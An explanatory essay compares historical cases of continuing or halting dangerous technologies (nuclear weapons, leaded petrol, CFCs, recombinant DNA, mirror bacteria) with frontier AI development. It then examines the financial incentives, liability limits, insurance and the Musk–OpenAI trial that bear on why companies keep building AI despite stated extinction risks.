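Many scientists went to Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed its atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one. In 1954 testimony reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, said the scientists believed that "the nation which first obtained one would win the war" and that the Germans were far ahead. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb.

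The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat then asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his memoir, he says General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already shocked him that March by remarking over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting on the same side as the Americans. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, an obituary, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

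Rotblat's colleagues gave him several reasons why they stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

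He was recalling conversations from some forty years earlier, so his ranking of the reasons is only an impression. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave a similar account under oath in 1954. Bethe was "unhappy to admit" that he had paid little attention to the moral questions during the war. He said there was a hard job to do, and he began thinking about those questions only around the time the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

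Rotblat's departure had little chance of influencing anyone. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not learn that there was an argument for leaving, whereas Coxon could publish his reasons for resigning.

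### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller and several allies in science, Congress and the military wanted the United States to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers what to do.

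The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the chance of producing it within five years was better than even, but objected that its power had no inherent limit and that using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. Six wrote that it "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

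These men were not against nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and for a study of how to produce more nuclear material. They also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. The majority wrote that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi added that a country breaking the pledge would have to test its weapon, and that other countries could probably detect the test.

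*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) summarises the argument for building the bomb, which was that the Soviets were bound to succeed sooner or later, so if the United States held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst surrendering. Teller had held a version of this view since at least October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years.

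Of the three advisers Truman appointed, one opposed the hydrogen bomb, one favoured it and one was undecided. By the time they met him on 31 January 1950, he had made up his mind, according to Oxford University Press's blog. "What the hell are we waiting for?" he asked. David Lilienthal, the opponent, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, timed the meeting at seven minutes. In a statement issued the same day, Truman said work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). Fermi and Rabi had wanted to try for a pledge before work started.

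#### What "technically sweet" meant

In April 1954, a government board was considering whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, in part because he had allegedly held up the hydrogen bomb. He told the board that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about how to use it only once they have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. People often quote the line as a general truth about scientists. Ethics Unwrapped, for example, uses it to explain why AI researchers would find it hard to stop for six months while their competitors carried on.

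In the transcript, Oppenheimer makes the remark for a narrower purpose, to explain why the committee might have written a different report in 1949 if it had known what its members learned by early 1951. Three days later he called the 1949 design "a tortured thing" and said it was possible to argue that you did not want it even if you could have it. After Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a configuration that worked, he said, the new programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and the only questions left were about what to do with the weapon.

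This may be because an elegant solution is hard to resist, or because a workable design changes the strategic position, since a rival can find it too. Oppenheimer gave the board both reasons. He said that if the committee had known what he knew by 1954, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands.

He was also defending himself when he testified, and it helped his case to show that he had supported the bomb once it made technical sense. Earlier in the same session he had said that the committee's objection in 1949 "was that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". But eight days before that committee met, he had written to a fellow member that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". The sweetness of a technical problem was probably one of several influences on him, and his remark about it can't show how strong it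 was.

Bethe's testimony makes the motives easier to tell apart. In October 1949 he refused Teller's invitation to work on the bomb after a long conversation with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would be like. They agreed that even the winner would lose what it was fighting for. Bethe joined after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, mainly because he hoped to prove that the bomb was impossible, which would have protected both sides. The 1951 discovery ended that hope. Bethe admired the new idea, but the reason he gave for building the bomb was that the United States should have it before the Soviet Union did. He told the board, "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing."

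#### What restraint would have cost

York, who had directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In reality, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, about 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

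In the worst case that York considered plausible, the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their hydrogen bomb on the same date as they actually did. They would still have exploded a smaller, partly thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the United States would have responded with a crash programme, which York estimated would have produced a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. The two countries would have been within months of each other, and the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no American test to show them that a better design existed and no fallout from it to analyse. He thought the chance was much less than even that delay would have allowed the two countries to agree not to build the weapon at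 all.

York reconstructed this in hindsight and could not consult Soviet archives. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account makes it look even less likely than York supposed that both countries would have given up the bomb. It does not weaken York's argument that restraint was safe, because York's worst case already assumes that the Soviets keep developing the bomb.

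### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale despite warnings that it was dangerous, though no enemy was threatening to develop it first. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped engines from knocking, a kind of uneven burning that limited their power. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on company archives, lists scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere who wrote to Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, about the danger before the product went on sale. One of them, who had worked with the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether it might endanger the public, Midgley replied in December 1922 that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although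 no actual experimental data has been taken".

Midgley had lead poisoning in the winter of 1922–23. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* reports that he and three colleagues had digestive trouble and low body temperatures, and that he wrote that his lungs were affected and he needed to stop all work. By March he had nearly recovered, and that month he calculated that the company could take a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

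In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths at the plants of the three companies involved, General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont. Midgley told reporters that the workers had been careless. He poured the liquid over his hands in front of the reporters and then breathed its fumes for about a minute.

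Midgley could admit that concentrated lead was dangerous and still tell himself that the petrol was safe. He had become ill from handling the concentrate in a laboratory, while the public would breathe exhaust from a very dilute mixture. His performance for the press is harder to excuse, because he knew from experience what the concentrate could do.

The companies' main defence was that they had no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Three years earlier, he had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo, and Standard Oil was already selling petrol blended with benzene that one of its executives rated as equal or superior. Kovarik argues that historians were wrong to accept the companies' claim. Alcohol did have a drawback, since it had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel, whereas a penny's worth of lead treated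 a gallon. But the researchers at General Motors also believed they could make more money from lead.

After the deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. A federal committee studied garage workers for a few months and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a general ban. It warned that years of exposure might show otherwise and asked for the research to continue. For about four decades, nearly all of that research came from Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the company that sold the additive. Kehoe held that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless below a certain level. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* argues that the industry held off regulation for 50 years largely because it was the main funder of health research.

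In a 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The geochemist Clair Patterson kept finding lead in his samples while trying to measure the age of the Earth, and in 1965 he reported that the northern hemisphere's air contained about 1,000 times the natural amount. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths to leaded petrol.

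The phase-out of leaded petrol in the United States began for a different reason. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and General Motors wanted to achieve them with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The company had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, so it had more to gain from unleaded petrol. The average blood lead level of young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

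### CFCs

A few years after his work on lead, Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants. Unlike the gases they replaced, they were neither flammable nor poisonous, and for more than forty years nobody had good evidence that they did any harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

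DuPont, which had been a partner in leaded petrol, was the world's largest producer of CFCs. It disputed the theory but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but little else happened until 1985, when British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated regions. Later amendments to the Montreal agreement required a complete phase-out.

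The Montreal Protocol addressed the fear that competitors would carry on making CFCs. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not expect to take over the market by refusing to sign. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

DuPont also expected to sell the replacements, which cost more than CFCs and had little chance in the market until everyone had to switch. Historians disagree about how much this influenced the company compared with its earlier promise and the new evidence. But it is an important difference from leaded petrol, because the companies selling lead would have earned less from the alternatives available in the 1920s.

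### Experiments that biologists put off

Biologists have twice called for restraint before anyone came to harm. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other scientists were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, some of whom had helped invent the method for combining DNA from different species, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks.

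By most accounts researchers complied with the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. It ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided that most of the work could resume under safeguards. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the scientists agreed not to attempt the most dangerous ones for the time being. The feared epidemics did not occur, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years.

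These scientists gave up relatively little by stopping. Their field was small, most of them depended on public money, and they expected to start again soon. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, did not exist until 1976. Berg thought the timing had been essential, and wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should deal with such concerns early, because it is too late once corporate researchers dominate a field.

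The more recent case concerns mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such an organism and that few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. Some of them had worked towards creating one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research. The group asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria, but wanted work to continue on individual mirror-image molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs.

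The biologists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Bethe had hoped that countries would renounce the hydrogen bomb more easily than the atomic bomb because nobody had built a hydrogen bomb yet, and the biologists have a better chance of testing that idea than he had. But giving up something that nobody can make yet is a small sacrifice, and it will be harder to give up if a laboratory gets within a year or two of success.

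### What separates the cases

| Case | Outcome | Who warned | Who gained from going on | How visible was the harm? | Was there a substitute? | Could rivals be bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Continued | Rotblat and a few others, privately | US government and military; scientists' careers | Not visible until 1945, but intended | Conventional war against Japan | Germany had given up; no agreement with the Soviet Union |
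| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Continued | The government's own scientific advisers | Military, weapons laboratories, politicians who wanted an answer to the Soviet test | Easy to foresee after Hiroshima | Large atomic bombs | Uncertain; tests were detectable, but nobody tried |
| Leaded petrol, from 1922 | Continued for about 50 years | Toxicologists and public health experts | General Motors, Standard Oil, DuPont | Workers' deaths were obvious; harm to the public was slow | Yes, but less profitable for the sellers of lead | Yes, by national law |
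| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Paused, then resumed under rules | Scientists in the field | Researchers; hardly any companies yet | None | Safer experiments and weakened bacteria | Yes; small field with shared funders |
| CFCs, 1974–96 | Phased out in rich countries | Atmospheric chemists | DuPont and other producers | Invisible until 1985, then dramatic | Yes, and existing producers could sell it | Yes, through a treaty with trade restrictions |
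| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Not created so far | Scientists in the field, some of whom had worked towards them | Hardly anyone yet | None | Mirror-image molecules for drugs | Unknown; nobody is close |

Visible harm does not reliably explain why people stopped in some cases and went on in others. The ozone hole helped end the use of CFCs, but geneticists stopped before anyone had been hurt, and leaded petrol stayed on sale after a string of horrifying deaths. Expert warnings were not enough either. The United States developed the hydrogen bomb against the advice of a committee that few groups could have matched in expertise.

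A better guide is how much the people who had to stop would lose by it. The geneticists lost a few months, and DuPont had replacements to sell. The makers of leaded petrol stood to lose a fortune, and Truman thought stopping would put the country's defence at risk. It also mattered whether the people who were worried had the power to decide. Berg could cancel his own experiment, but Oppenheimer's committee could only advise Truman, who had other advisers too.

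The cases don't establish that people stop when they can bind their rivals and continue when they can't. The United States never proposed the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The makers of leaded petrol carried on even though they had no foreign enemy and their government could have bound them all.

Six cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a random sample. People remember warnings that came true and forget most of the others. In 1971 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that trying to create babies by in vitro fertilisation would be unethical because nobody could rule out harm to the child. Doctors went ahead, and more than ten million people have been born through the method. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued because they feared it would create a black hole that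 swallowed the Earth. Physicists had checked the argument and found it wrong, and they switched the machine on. A list with many such cases would make going on despite warnings look more sensible.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Scientists who quietly abandon a dangerous idea leave little for historians to find, so restraint may be more common than it seems. And if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so humanity's survival of its inventions so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

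### What AI shares with each group

AI has several things in common with the dangerous technologies that people continued to develop. Its builders expect enormous profits, as the makers of leaded petrol did, and they control access to their strongest models, so outsiders depend on them for much of the evidence about the danger. The American government fears a foreign rival, as it did in 1950. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI developers with Midgley and other inventors who harmed themselves. It adds that the comparison fails in one respect, because Midgley persuaded himself that his product was safe, while several heads of AI companies say openly that theirs might not be. In that respect the companies are more like Bethe, who wished a weapon were impossible but helped to build it because he thought someone else would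 build it first.

AI also shares some features with the technologies that people gave up or paused. Many of the warnings come from people who do the work, as they did in genetics. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and a fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so an agreement on AI would also need to cover few producers. The catastrophe that people fear from AI has not happened, but geneticists also acted before the harm they feared had occurred.

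But the geneticists acted before there was an industry to protect. Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, which is very late by Berg's standard. DuPont could give up CFCs and go on selling refrigerants, whereas an AI company that stopped building stronger models would have to rely on its existing ones while its competitors improved theirs. An agreement that covered all the companies would remove that disadvantage, but it would need a way to detect cheating. Fermi and Rabi could rely on the explosion from a nuclear test to reveal a violation, but training an AI model produces no such signal.

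## How far does money explain it?

The simplest explanation of why people build AI they think could kill everyone is that it makes them rich. In 1923 Thomas Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could earn his company about $36 million a year. The sums in AI are far larger, even after adjusting for inflation.

Economists can show how money might lead even a sensible person to build technology that could kill them, although they couldn't spend the money if it did. A lawsuit between OpenAI's founders has also made public what one of them wrote about money in his private notes.

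### How much money there is

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Most of the AI spending goes on data centres, the chips inside them and the power to run them. The four companies' forecasts for the whole year have risen since January, although Microsoft cut its forecast slightly in October.

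| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The same companies spent a record $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. They have promised to spend nearly $2.4 trillion more in future years, according to 金融界's *美四大科技巨头，竞逐AI，合计承诺投入近2.4万亿美元* (2026), an automated digest of company filings and press reports. Some of Meta's data-centre leases run for 30 years. Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Commitments like these make it harder to stop, because a company owes rent on a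 data centre whether or not it trains models there.

Individuals have also gained financially. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in it, Newsday reported. When Meta set up a laboratory in 2025 to develop superintelligence, it recruited researchers with multi-million-dollar offers, according to Fortune (2025).

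Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. But Anthropic raised $81 billion two weeks after the worst day, so the fall had not cut off funding for frontier AI.

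### Private gain, shared loss

Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) explains how someone who cares about humanity could still choose to endanger it. She imagines a person who can either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. This person believes that models will become deadly at some size and that there is a 1% chance this one is deadly. Calling it off would badly damage their career.

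The choice can be written as a small calculation. Let *c* be what the person would lose by cancelling and *V* the value they place on humanity's future, both measured in careers, and let *p* be the chance that the model is the dangerous one. Cancelling is worth it to them only if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the person in Grace's example would lose a tenth of their career's value by cancelling the model. They would cancel only if 0.01 × *V* is greater than 0.1, where *V* is the value they place on humanity's future, measured in careers. *V* would therefore have to be more than ten. The person values that future "a lot, but not ten times more than their career", so they deploy the model.

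Other people would see the choice differently. If each of the eight billion people alive stood to lose something worth one career, a 1% risk to all of them would mean an expected loss of 80 million careers, while the person deciding saves a tenth of one. Economists would call this an extreme externality. It doesn't require anyone to be unusually selfish, since, as Grace points out, people rarely give large parts of their wealth to strangers who need it more.

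Customers face a similar choice. In another of Grace's examples, someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. This person believes such systems are gradually taking control away from humanity and dislikes this, but one more customer makes almost no difference, and using the AI saves $9,900. If millions of people reason this way, the company that makes the AI lawyer has plenty of money to build a better one.

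The result of the calculation depends heavily on the probability. If the chance of disaster were 10% instead of 1%, the person should cancel even if they valued humanity's future at only one career. At that level, even a completely selfish person should cancel if the disaster would come soon, because dying would cost them the rest of their career and everything else they care about. Grace's argument works best if the disaster would come late. She thinks that in many scenarios the harm would take decades to arrive, and the person who caused it would already have had the career. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but his figure covers all AI, and the chance for any single model would be lower.

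The person should also count only the risk that cancelling would remove. If there is a 90% chance that another company would deploy a similar model anyway, cancelling removes only a tenth of the 1% risk, and the threshold rises from ten careers to a hundred. This is the replacement argument, the claim that refusing would change nothing because someone else would do the same work. In this example, believing that a competitor would probably deploy anyway raises the threshold as much as a tenfold increase in greed would.

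Grace's argument shows that someone with fairly ordinary values could go on building, but it can't show that anyone has done so for this reason. Nobody knows how much Sam Altman values humanity relative to a career, and a suitable choice of *V* could justify almost any decision.

### A company can't lose more than it owns

The law usually deals with externalities by making people pay for the harm they do. If a factory poisons a river, the owners may have to compensate everyone downstream, which gives them a reason to install a filter. But a company can pay out only what it has, and its shareholders can lose only what they put in. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay for the harm "judgment-proof".

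Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion in harm, somewhat less than half of the world's annual output. The expected loss is 1% of $50 trillion, or $500 billion. But even if the courts took everything the company owns, they could collect only $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most 1% of that, or $10 billion. Other people bear the remaining $490 billion of expected loss.

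If the company could halve the risk by spending $20 billion on safety, it would reduce the expected harm by $250 billion, an excellent bargain for the world. But its own expected liability would fall by only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about profit would not spend the money.

The company in the example is about as large as the real ones. A share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The real expected liability would probably be lower than the maximum, because victims would have to prove that the company caused their losses. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would face no liability, because nobody would be left to sue.

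#### What insurance could correct

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can sometimes reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. An insurer who would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company, charge more if its practices are risky and refuse cover if they are reckless. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. An annual premium also makes overconfident founders take account of a disaster they might otherwise ignore because it may never happen.

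Trout expects insurance to do little about ordinary product faults, because customers already punish companies for those. He thinks it could do most about catastrophes that hit people who never bought the product, but he doubts that AI companies would buy such cover voluntarily. He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophe with one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would also stop a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably welcome more demand for AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

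Insurers can run out of money too. If the $1 trillion company held a $100 billion policy, the victims of a $50 trillion disaster could collect $1.1 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The same policy would make much more difference for a small developer with few assets, or in an accident that did $50 billion of damage. For the largest disasters, the main benefit of insurance would come from the inspections.

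An insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction or to prevent it, because nobody would survive to make a claim. Insurance would reduce that risk only where precautions against smaller disasters also happened to guard against extinction.

### Investors and the end of the world

When technology company heads discuss the risks of investing in AI, they usually mean investing too little. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", NBC DFW reported. He said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out", according to TIME. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he would rather risk that than have Meta build too slowly and be out of position when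 superintelligence arrived.

Heavy spending on AI can make sense for a company. Google or Meta could survive wasting a few years' profits on data centres that nobody needs, but might not survive a rival owning the technology that replaces its main business. Mark Zuckerberg dismisses the danger of extinction, but Meta's spending puts pressure on people who take that danger seriously, because they have to compete with Meta for chips and staff.

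Some investors give reasons other than profit. Vinod Khosla put $50 million into OpenAI when it was valued at $1 billion, twice his firm's largest previous initial investment. He sent his own backers a letter apologising for how foolhardy it looked. *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an interview in which Khosla said that the Chinese company Baidu had been recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters and that he wanted there to be "another AI effort in the West". He said this after the investment had paid off very well, which may have made it easier to remember a patriotic motive. But the letter suggests that he did not think of the investment as easy money.

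#### Why share prices don't contain a warning

An investor who takes extinction seriously still has little reason to avoid AI shares. Suppose she can buy shares in an AI company or a chain of bakeries, and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it does, both investments are worthless to her. If it doesn't, she expects the AI company to do much better. So the possibility of extinction doesn't affect her choice, unless she thinks her own money will make it more likely. That helps explain why, as S&P's Naveen Sarma said, investors don't raise the subject.

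She also can't easily bet on doom, because if she won, nobody would be around to pay her. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this in 2017. Caplan, who thought the world would survive, paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed the money at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which is a good deal only for someone who doubts he will have to repay it.

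If enough people shared Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will kill them, interest rates would rise, because those people would see little point in saving. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops this idea and points out that optimists should also push rates up. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less need to save and would like to borrow against their future wealth. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains.

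In an earlier version of the argument, made in 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their argument predates most of the current spending, so it is weak evidence of what investors expect now. The inference is also weaker for extinction than for growth, because someone who gives extinction a 20% chance still has to save for retirement in the other 80% of cases.

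Even if interest rates did respond, they would be a poor way to slow AI development, because higher rates make every long-term investment more expensive, from power stations to housing, and not just investment in the companies that create the danger.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about money

In August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity he had paid for into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 and produced evidence that the people involved never expected to publish, which is rare in arguments about motives.

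Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described OpenAI's history in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 because they wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a very broad range of tasks. They agreed not to organise it for private gain and to make safety "a first-class requirement". Musk gave about $38 million.

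By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised that AGI would need far more money than they could raise from donors, and they began to discuss adding a for-profit company. That September, Brockman wrote in his personal files, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" and the founders' ability to choose. In November, days after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit.

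Brockman also expressed scruples in the same notes. He wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". The judge thought these passages could suggest that he meant to deceive Musk. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) pointed out that other readings are possible, and that a judge at that stage has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the party resisting dismissal.

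OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). They show that Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever favored a for-profit with a public mission, but preferred the nonprofit to merging with Musk's car company, Tesla. Much of the discussion is about how to raise enough money to compete. The extracts give context for several lines that Musk's lawyers had quoted, but they don't include the line about making a billion dollars or the one about "the billions".

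Brockman had to explain the first of those lines in court, where he said he had meant that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not. He also testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, and that the nonprofit's stake in the business, worth as much as $200 billion, had made it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

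OpenAI also attacked Musk's motives, saying that in 2017 he had wanted a majority of the shares and full control, and had talked of accumulating $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that Musk had first demanded 90%, DW reported. These accounts come from his opponents. In Musk's favour, he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and not to him. But in 2025 he had put together a group of for-profit investors to bid $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and he now develops AI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company that he controls. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and expert witness for Musk, told the court that the financial rewards of reaching AGI first might make safety "a secondary consideration". When OpenAI's side asked whether this applied to Musk, Russell agreed that it would if Musk was developing AGI.

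The trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* stressed. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding, Fortune (2026) reported.

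Brockman's notes are strong evidence that he wanted to be very rich, but they don't show that he would have stopped working on AI without the prospect of wealth. He had already been doing it for nearly two years at a nonprofit, and wealth is one of several considerations in the notes. They are also only one man's notes, and nobody has published an equivalent from Altman or Dario Amodei.

The evidence is clearer that OpenAI needed other people's money. According to Brockman's notes, Musk warned that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that the project needed $10 billion. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion for a share of profits capped at $20 billion. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a cap of $60 billion that was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. Even founders with no interest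 in wealth would have needed investors who expected a profit.

### What employees stand to lose

Most people who build frontier AI will never own a billion dollars in shares, but they earn enough to make leaving painful. In a story that Ethics Unwrapped repeats from a 2024 New Yorker article by Andrew Marantz, a senior employee at an AI start-up put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. Asked how he could keep helping to build it, he replied that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car."

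The remark sounds like pure greed, though it may have been a joke. But if he believed that resigning would not change the 50%, he saw himself as choosing only whether to have a nice house when the end came. Marantz allowed that the motive could be simple greed, a subtle form of denial or ambition.

Money can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He also said he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel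 equity. OpenAI removed the terms and told most former employees that they were free to speak.

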